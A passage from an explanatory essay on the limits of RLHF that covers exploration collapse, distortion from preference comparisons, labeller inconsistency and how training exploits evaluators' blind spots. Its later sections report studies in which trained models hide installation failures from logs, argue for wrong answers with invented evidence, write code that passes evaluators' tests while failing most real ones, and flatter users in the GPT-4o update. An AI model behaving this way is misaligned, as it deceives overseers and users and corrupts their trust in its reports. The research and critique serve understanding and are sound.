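This matters most when developers alternate between labelling and training. After each round of training, the updated policy produces the answers that labellers compare next. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this cycle and says it has worked for models including Claude and Llama.

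Suppose the developers collect 1,000 pairs in each round, keep $\beta$ at 0.5, and use the latest policy as the new starting model each time. In the first round, about 180 pairs contain one N and one F. Training then reduces N's share to 2%, so only about 39 pairs in the second round contain both. The third round has about seven such pairs, and the fourth has about one. If labellers learned about self-testing by then, they would have almost no pairs in which to act on it. Developers can slow this down by always measuring the penalty from the original model, which would hold N at 2% in this example. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, a single round of training leaves N in about one in 43,000 answers.

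A good strategy can get stuck at a low probability even if labellers judge it correctly. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a method that repeatedly samples two answers from the current policy, asks for a preference and retrains. They consider a problem with just two possible answers and labels that contain only ordinary noise. For small $\beta$ there is a starting model with which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does, the method stays clearly short of the best policy for at least

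$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 260 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.02, and about 134,000 when it is 0.01. The proof picks an unfavourable starting model, so it shows what can happen and not what usually does.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, saw something similar in small language models that played text puzzles. A key normally opens a chest, though it sometimes fails by chance. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. For one kind of chest, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch tools. The reward depended only on getting out of the room, so no labeller could undervalue the hammer.

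The researchers varied how often the games used for pretraining showed the switch. When it appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, nine out of ten training runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training removed between a quarter and a half of the hammer's already small probability, because the key still earned plenty of rewards and reinforcing it made the hammer less likely. Whether a run learned to switch depended on how many groups included at least one attempt that switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning when the expected number of such groups was about 35. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 out of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

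When the reward is accurate, spending more money so that N appears more often can partly overcome its rarity. Rarity is a worse problem when labellers undervalue N, because they would vote against it most of the extra times it appeared.

*What Broke & Why* describes the same loop in general terms. Training raises the probability of whatever has worked, so the model tries fewer alternatives and discovers fewer new successes, which narrows the next round further. The loop can also reinforce errors that many of a model's own answers share. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a method that uses no labels and rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model tends to collapse onto the majority answer and can stop producing the correct one altogether.

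Developers can reward the model for continuing to explore. Hwang and Hwang found that a bonus for rare answers prevented the collapse on a set of mathematics problems and preserved more correct answers, although a single sampled answer was less likely to be right. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) gave extra reward for unusual solution ideas and kept three families of models from narrowing as they did under standard training. Xie and colleagues added an exploration bonus to preference training itself, and in a small test it matched other methods with significantly fewer labels.

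Xie and colleagues hope that exploration could eventually take models beyond human ability, but that depends on people recognizing the good ideas it produces. With an exploration bonus, more labellers would see self-testing, but 70% of them would still choose rereading.

### When the reward model might get it right anyway

A reward model learns which features of answers go with being chosen across many comparisons, so it may score N correctly if people judge similar answers well. Suppose labellers choose the better answer 80% of the time when the question is about practising the piano or working through old exam papers, but only 30% of the time when it is about testing yourself on vocabulary. If vocabulary makes up a tenth of these comparisons, 75% of the labels are correct. A reward model that treats them all as cases of active practice will score N above F, even though most people who compared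 the two chose F.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out when a model can correct its teacher in this way. Their theorems are about classification, but the reasoning applies here too. The wrongly labelled examples need many correctly labelled neighbours, and the model has to treat most neighbours alike, so that it can't copy the teacher's mistake without also getting some of those neighbours wrong. They assume the teacher is wrong about less than half of each class. The labels meet that condition for active practice as a whole, but not for vocabulary alone. The result therefore depends on which answers the reward model treats as similar, which nobody specifies directly.

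Lang and colleagues give the example of a rule that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. A model that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly and learn nothing else, but a model built on a representation of the sentence's meaning did better than the rule, even on reviews that contained neither word.

Cunningham describes another route, in which a model learns the effect of one factor from one group of people and the effect of a second factor from another group. The model can then answer a question about the combination that neither group could. For example, some labellers might value advice to spread study over several days, and others might value advice to review mistakes. A reward model could then give a high score to a plan that combined the two in a way no labeller had considered. This route requires the labellers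 to be right about the parts, so it helps more with unfamiliar combinations than with a part that everyone dislikes.

The policy can also generalize. In one of the puzzle runs, the policy never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because switching had succeeded on the other obstacles. But generalization can also spread labellers' bias against a strategy. If labellers consistently reject self-testing for vocabulary, the reward model may also score practice exams too low, even though the labellers would have judged those correctly.

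More labels can make a helpful generalization less likely. A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons may not distinguish vocabulary from other kinds of practice, but with enough comparisons it can learn that people make an exception for vocabulary. Similarly, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), strong models trained on a weaker model's labels often improved at first and then learned the weaker model's mistakes.

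Developers might also discard the better reward model, because a common test is how often a reward model agrees with human choices it wasn't trained on. On comparisons between F and N, a reward model that always prefers F will agree with people 70% of the time, compared with 30% for one that correctly prefers N.

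## Would perfect comparisons remove the limit?

Suppose the labellers knew how well every answer would turn out, never made mistakes, and compared as many pairs as the developers wanted. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on those comparisons could still leave a model far worse than it could have been. This is because a comparison records which answer is better but not by how much, and a model often has to accept a small loss on some questions to make a large gain on others.

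### An election among strategies

Zhao and colleagues assume that a model learns its strategies in pretraining, and that later training only changes which strategy it uses for which question. They say researchers still debate this, but cite some evidence for it, such as the finding that models already show reasoning behaviours before anyone trains them to reason. They also assume that a model can't always tell questions apart. Two algebra problems may look alike to it even though one suits a quick calculation and the other needs careful checking, so it has to treat both the same way.

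This makes training resemble an election in which the questions are the voters and the strategies are the candidates. Each question ranks the strategies by how well they answer it. In one of the paper's examples, shown here with specific numbers, the model can't distinguish three questions and has to use one strategy for all of them:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
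| Value on question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | **2.3** |
| Borda points | **4** | 2 | 3 |

C is the best choice, but a perfect labeller prefers A to C on two questions out of three. A wins each of those by 0.1, while C wins the third by 0.5, and the labels don't include these margins.

The last row uses a voting rule called the Borda count. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to the last. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained in the standard way, on enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, ranks the options exactly as a Borda count would. RLHF therefore favours A. Zhao and colleagues call C a "compromise candidate" because it does well on every question without coming first on any.

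Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these perfect labels gives A a score of about 0.47, C a score of 0 and B a score of −0.47. If the starting model uses the three strategies equally often and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, training raises A's share to about 99% and leaves C with less than 1%.

A better algorithm can't fix this. Suppose C were worth only 0.1 on each question. The labellers would make exactly the same choices as before, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right answer. An algorithm that uses only the comparisons can't distinguish the two situations.

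If the model could recognize the third question, it could use B there and A on the other two, for a total of 3. Better models presumably draw finer distinctions, but Zhao and colleagues assume that there will always be far more possible questions than a model can tell apart.

The same thing can happen when the voters are people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises applicants to American colleges. Every user knows what is good for them. Most are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though the information is only a slight nuisance to the majority and is extremely valuable to the minority.

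### How large the loss can be

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by its distortion, which is the value of the best available choice divided by the value of the choice that the votes produced. In the example above it is 2.3 divided by 2, or 1.15. Zhao and colleagues' main theorem says that it can be much larger. For any pretrained model with $m$ strategies, and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some way of valuing the answers for which

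$$\frac{\text{average value of the best model training could have produced}}{\text{average value of the model it did produce}} \;\ge\; \Omega\big(\sqrt{m}\big)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means that the ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of $m$, up to a constant factor, so quadrupling the number of strategies doubles the bound. The theorem holds even if the algorithm can obtain unlimited error-free comparisons, including new ones during training.

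A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Take 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of questions that the model can't tell apart, where each group ranks a different strategy first. Whatever the algorithm does, the model must use at least one of those ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Suppose this neglected favourite is worth 1 on its own group's questions, where every other strategy is worth almost nothing, and every strategy is worth about 0.01 on all other questions. The trained model then averages at most about 0.019, while a model that always used the neglected strategy would average about 0.109, nearly six times as much. The algorithm can't use the comparisons to avoid this, because they would be the same whichever group had the most at stake.

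In this proof, the values depend on what the algorithm did. The theorem therefore shows that no algorithm can guarantee a good result from comparisons alone, but it does not estimate how much a typical project loses.

The few measurements available suggest smaller losses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and checked the result against ratings they had held back. One method they tested, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of options that no other mix would beat in most comparisons. Its average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, and a method that took account of people's groups lowered this to 1.08. With only four coffees, though, there isn't much room for a large loss.

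*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared training on comparisons with training on numerical rewards in six simulated environments, and detected no loss in performance from using comparisons when both kinds of feedback were equally fine-grained. However, training on comparisons did worse than a standard algorithm with numerical rewards on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

Yu also describes a simple case where comparisons mislead. One action always earns 0. The other earns 1 nine times out of ten and loses 20 the rest of the time, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90% of comparisons, so training on them favours it. When outcomes don't depend on chance, Yu proves that the method moves towards better actions and that the best policy is stable. Comparisons are therefore most misleading when a strategy's usual result differs from its average result, such as when it is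 slightly worse on most questions but much better on a few.

### Inconsistent labellers can help

Inconsistent labels can show how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeller picks the better of two answers with probability $\sigma(c\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference in value and $c$ measures how consistent the labeller is, so the better answer gets a larger share of the votes when the difference is wider.

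When $c$ is 1, labellers prefer A to C about 52% of the time on each of the first two questions in the table, and C to A about 62% of the time on the third. Over all three questions, C wins about 52% of its comparisons with A, and it also wins the Borda count. When $c$ is 20, labellers almost always choose C on the third question, but they choose A 88% of the time on the other two. A then wins about 59% of the comparisons, so making labellers more careful leads training to pick the worse strategy.

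Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a general result of this kind for people who disagree. If every person's choices follow the formula, values lie between 0 and 1, and each person makes one comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{c}+1}{e^{c}-1}$$

The bound is about 1.08 when $c$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. It doesn't grow with the number of options, which makes it much less pessimistic than the bound for perfect labels. Nash learning achieves this bound. RLHF can do about twice as badly when $c$ is large, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $c$ once the penalty for moving away from the starting model is included.

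But developers can't count on this help. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) assumes a fixed formula that links differences in value to choices, and Zhao and colleagues reply that developers would need to know the formula in advance and can't verify it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a case where it fails. Almost everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would treat the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody observes how often people would choose each answer.

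Even knowing the formula behind labellers' choices may not be enough to remove the limit. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller comparing answers worth $u_1$ and $u_2$ picks the first with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. Answers worth 1 and 0.5 therefore produce the same labels as answers worth 0.02 and 0.01. Zhao and colleagues prove that the distortion in this model can grow in proportion to $m$ instead of its square root. Their proof allows some questions to matter far more than others overall, which the square-root result doesn't need.

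In practice, reward models probably do learn something about how strong preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that standard training often captures this implicitly, through how often people choose each answer and how the model generalizes. This is a reason to expect ordinary losses to be well below the worst case, but it doesn't help in the case of the spelling mistake and the medical advice.

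### Direct answers and backtracking

Zhao and colleagues think backtracking is a compromise candidate. A model that backtracks stops to check or redo earlier steps, which lengthens every answer and corrects some. In ten problems solved by DeepSeek's R1, which learned to reason largely from checked answers, they found that the vast majority of backtracks corrected nothing. R1 apparently couldn't tell when it needed to check, so it checked often.

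To see whether labellers would reward this habit, they took 50 questions from LiveBench and 50 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question ten times, discarded the wrong answers, and paired a short correct answer that didn't backtrack with a long one that did. Another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, then acted as the labeller, with either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a brief request to pick the better response.

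| Questions | Instructions | Preferred the direct answer | Preferred the backtracking answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | InstructGPT-style | 78% | 22% |
| MATH | Brief | 94% | 6% |
| LiveBench | InstructGPT-style | 52% | 41% |
| LiveBench | Brief | 70% | 30% |

Length explains part of this. When the researchers used the shortest backtracking answer instead of the longest, the 94% fell to 78%, but the direct answer still won in all four conditions. With at most 50 pairs per collection, the 52–41 split could easily be chance, but the results for MATH are much clearer.

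The experiment doesn't show how people would have chosen, since an AI model did all the judging. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) offers some indirect evidence. It found that R1's written reasoning was better training material than the alternatives tested, but people rated it the least comprehensible and the most demanding to read. People who find a text tiring may well mark it down, though the participants weren't comparing answers for training. A labeller who sees only the final answer couldn't penalize the backtracking.

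Both answers in every pair were also correct, so preferring the shorter one was sensible. The harm would come from the combined effect of many such choices. Suppose that backtracking gets 90% of questions right and answering directly gets 70%, and that their errors are independent. Exactly one strategy is right on 34% of questions, and a perfect labeller picks that one. On the other 66%, both are right or both are wrong, and the labeller prefers the direct answer 78% of the time, as in the first row of the table. The direct strategy then wins about 58% of all comparisons, despite being wrong three times as often. With the milder preference from the LiveBench row, backtracking would win about 56%. Whether comparisons suppress backtracking therefore depends on how much labellers dislike it and how often it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the experiment measured only the first.

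Backtracking may also be less valuable than the argument requires. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports that correct answers tend to contain fewer backtracks than wrong ones. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 attempts by a small reasoning model at competition problems. Attempts with early, isolated corrections often still reached a correct answer, while wrong answers more often had serious backtracks that continued and clustered late. Neither result shows that less backtracking would improve accuracy, because models may backtrack more on problems they are going to fail. But a labeller who dislikes a long run of backtracks may sometimes be noticing a real sign that the answer is likely to be wrong.

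Developers could tell labellers not to penalize backtracking. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, such instructions only work for good strategies the developers already know about.

### Asking how much better

One simple remedy is to have labellers declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better. In the three-question example, they would treat A and C as equal on the first two questions. If tied strategies share their points, C gets 4 Borda points, A gets 3 and B gets 2, so the best strategy wins. Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only for a narrow range of problems, such as those where an answer either succeeds or fails.

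A more general remedy is to ask for some numbers. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) describes a voting method that starts from each voter's full ranking of $m$ candidates. Each voter says how much their top candidate is worth to them, and the method then searches the ranking for the point where candidates fall below some fraction of that value, such as half. Repeating the search for smaller fractions gives a rough value for every candidate. This takes on the order of $\log^2 m$ questions per voter and keeps the distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are. The method still works if the answers are off by a constant factor, and questions such as "Is this at least three times as good?" also work.

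Zhao and colleagues present this as a small amount of extra data, but in their analogy each voter is a question that someone might ask the model. With 1,000 strategies, $\log^2 m$ is about 100 (in base 2), so every question would need roughly 100 scores as well as a full ranking. Developers would have to collect far fewer and rely on a reward model to generalize from them.

Developers can also train reward models on grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" without reducing them to plain choices. The models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. But a grade has no fixed size, so developers can't use it to work out how many slight improvements are worth one large one.

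Whitfill and Slocum instead collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much labellers would pay to replace one answer with another, though nobody paid. Labellers said naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The researchers then compared ordinary DPO with a version that learned from the amounts.

In their first test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for plain comparisons. In the second test, an existing reward model supplied the labels, and training on its exact scores produced about 50% more reward than plain comparisons did. The third test used the real judgements to train a chatbot. Both versions favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without),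 but weighting each case by what labellers would pay raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model with GPT-4, the version trained on amounts won 5.9% of the time and the other won 3.8%.

These results are encouraging, and the first test is the most direct because people judged whole models. But the two versions were also trained with different formulas, so the amounts may not explain the whole difference. The real chatbot's gains were small, and it did worse on style.

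Numbers can also be less reliable than comparisons. Yu found that AI judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two results than when they scored each one separately. Asking labellers what an improvement is worth may avoid some of this problem, because they still see both answers side by side. Training also has to preserve the scale of the numbers. On Yu's gamble with the rare loss of 20, a popular algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of attempts chose the worse action in all 20 runs, even though it received the actual rewards.

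Scores also don't correct for labellers' ignorance. A labeller who wrongly thinks that rereading works better than self-testing would offer to pay for the rereading plan, and the more they offered, the more strongly training would push the model towards it.

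## How reliable are labellers' judgements, and does training exploit their mistakes?

Real labellers often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier answers, unlike the perfect labellers in Zhao and colleagues' proof.

The early RLHF papers measured reliability by giving two people the same pair of answers and counting how often they chose the same one. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 73% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% between its researchers and its crowdworkers, and calls that poor. Experts did little better when comparing summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers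 agreed with one another 73% of the time, and *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) gives 60% for an earlier experiment. The researchers' agreement on summaries ranged from about 65% for the hardest pairs to 80% for the easiest, and reached about 95% for pairs they had discussed.

These numbers say less about accuracy than they seem to. If two people each choose the better answer with probability $p$, and they make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

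$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% is therefore equally consistent with labellers who are right about 84% of the time and labellers who are right about 16% of the time, because labellers who make the same mistakes also agree with each other.

When labellers compared summaries for OpenAI, most of their errors seem to have been independent mistakes, which averaging removes. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the figure of about 78% expected if all the mistakes were independent. But these measurements don't detect mistakes that labellers and researchers shared, because those count as agreement.

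Vague instructions cause some of the disagreement. In the *BeaverTails* (2023) project, 70 full-time workers marked answers as harmful or harmless, and at first they and the researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer could count as harmless. The team attributed this to overly simple criteria and revised them, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The workers had learned to apply the researchers' standard, so their labels would miss anything it left out.

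### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at how often the same person gives conflicting scores in two public datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, one participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where participants rate how harmful a request is, one participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

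PluriHarms contains three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to be equivalent. In 17% of cases, a participant's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

When the researchers then removed the participants who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of requests. Average ratings also rose, because the more consistent participants tended to see more harm. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels in one direction rather than cancelling out. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict themselves by much, so removing inconsistent participants may partly have selected for strict ones. The researchers don't know whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences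 when one answer is clearly better than another.

Asking labellers to explain their choices may not reveal much either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and said they had picked it. They missed the swap in 91% of 200 cases. One participant chose a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, for being specific and accurate.

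The experiment suggests that a sensible-sounding reason is weak evidence that the labeller understood the answer. We can't use it to estimate how many labels are wrong, because no ordinary labelling project swaps answers like this.

Wu also tested which mistakes matter most by reversing 30% of the labels in a training set. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs left the reward model's signal largely intact, but reversing them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. Labellers presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so an overall error rate probably understates the damage.

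### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

Training and expertise don't necessarily make people agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists didn't know whether GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 or Llama 3.2 had written each answer. After spending 90 minutes together going through the rating scales and practising, each psychiatrist scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm.

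The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. The values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The experts disagreed more about answers on suicide than about answers on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so they were least reliable where a mistake could do the most harm.

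The lowest agreement figure was for boundaries, which covers how clearly an answer explains the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5, including 96% of those that a colleague had given 4. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which zero is the level expected by chance, was −0.203 for this factor.

Interviews showed why the psychiatrists' scores differed. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied with answers that didn't claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Jafari and colleagues argue that both positions are defensible, and that averaging the scores produces one that neither psychiatrist agrees with.

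Some of this disagreement would have disappeared if the psychiatrists had compared answers with each other instead of scoring each one. A strict rater and a lenient one can give very different scores and still prefer the same answer, but the researchers' measure counts the difference in strictness as disagreement. With only three raters, one unusual person also has a large effect. Even when comparing answers, though, someone who gives 92% of them the same score will often have no preference to report, at least on that factor.

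One way to tell a disagreement about facts from one about values is to ask whether learning what happened next would settle it. The psychiatrists are a harder case than the study plans. One of them worried that a safe but cold answer would make people close the chat and not try again, which is a prediction that could be wrong. But how much risk to accept to keep someone talking is a question of values, and knowing the outcome wouldn't settle it. A single score for empathy or safety mixes the two, so collecting more of the same scores can't separate them.

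### Two errors from one gap

Agreement rates compare people with people. Finding out whether labellers miss good work, or reward bad work, requires comparing their judgements with the truth.

Labellers rewarded a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because they couldn't tell from their camera angle that the grasp wasn't real. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. Labellers might also have marked down a success if the robot had grasped the object from behind, where they couldn't see its fingers.

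Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define the two errors together. Let $G$ be the true value of what the model did, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that a labeller would expect from the part they can see. Then

$$E^{+} = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^{-} = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^{+}$ is how much the labeller overrates it, and $E^{-}$ is how much they underrate it.

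In the running example, the true pass rates are 90% for self-testing and 60% for rereading. Suppose a labeller, who can't see the test, expects 50% and 70% instead. They underrate self-testing by 40 points and overrate rereading by 10. Because they expect rereading to do 20 points better, training on their choices leads to rereading, even though its true pass rate is 30 points lower.

Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to the labeller isn't the best one, moving from the best policy to the best-looking one must increase the labeller's average overrating, reduce their average underrating, or both. The move raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value must rise. That difference equals the average overrating minus the average underrating, so overrating must increase or underrating must decrease. In the example, the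 difference rises from −40 to +10, and both changes occur.

The paper calls it "deceptive inflation" when labellers overrate a model more, and "overjustification" when a change that makes them underrate it less also makes its results worse. Neither term requires the model to intend anything. A model that recommends rereading because people like it counts as inflating its performance, although most people wouldn't call that deception.

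Two toy examples show how the errors trade off. In both, an agent installs software and the labeller reads only the log. In the first example, an installation can fail, and the agent can suppress the error message. When the log shows nothing, the labeller can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the labeller rarely suspects a hidden failure, the agent learns to hide failures. In the second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. A labeller who suspects that the agent skipped the installation gives it too little credit, so the agent learns to print a long report that the labeller would rather not read. Simulations with an artificial labeller matched these predictions in almost every case.

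Telling labellers to be more suspicious is only a partial solution, because it lowers the reward for quiet successes as well as hidden failures. Letting labellers see more of what happened does help. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a labeller whose beliefs don't change during training. A real labeller might eventually learn that silent logs often mean something went wrong.

### Do models learn to fool people?

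Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure whether training exploits labellers' mistakes, using real people and tasks with known answers. Their results are among the most direct evidence on the question, and among the most disputed.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model had to pick one of two answers and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

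The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's earlier judgements of arguments about these passages, and another with a general reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

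The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether a model had been trained with RLHF.

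| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly ever made the models more correct, but people approved of them more often afterwards. The last column gives the false-positive rate on only those questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, became less accurate, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

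The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the evaluator's first test.

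The researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the explanations weren't convincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This result is closer than the others to the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe, because people couldn't tell that the model had improved.

### The failed replication

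Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. When scoring answers to the reading questions, both reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

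The model in training was also missing most of the story, because the code cut the passages down to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. When they reran the original setup, the model ended up giving the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

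They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup.

To find out how much of the gain came from the newer model, they took the stories away again and kept the other changes. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the stories. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It no longer did, so the newer model or the reasoning step accounts for that part of the difference.

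The critics doubt that this experiment shows how much models would mislead people in a normal RLHF pipeline, where developers would treat the missing stories as bugs, though they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story deliberately, because real labellers don't have time to check a long text. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and they still describe the misleading behavior as unintended. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly too strong, since an appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without the story, but a reader could easily miss it.

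The critics have the stronger argument about realism, because a reward model that isn't given the passage can't search it for a quotation, which a labeller can do even in three minutes.

However, the critics' replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, had become more convincing. If they had, by as much as in the original study, the wrong answers that people accept would have fallen from about 24% of all answers (51% wrong, of which people accept 46.7%) to about 20% (28% wrong, of which they accept 70.2%). People would then have ended up with fewer false beliefs even though they were worse at catching errors.

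The programming result also still holds, though the evidence for it is weaker than before. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. The critics did not retrain the programming model.

The two experiments suggest that what a model learns depends on how much of the truth its reward can detect. When the reward model had no access to the story, the model could raise its reward only by becoming more persuasive, whereas with access, being right was rewarded. Labellers fall somewhere between these two cases, and closer to the first when they are short of time or don't know the subject well enough.

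### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a real product involved user ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, the company says it believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI released several changes together, including one to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy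 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

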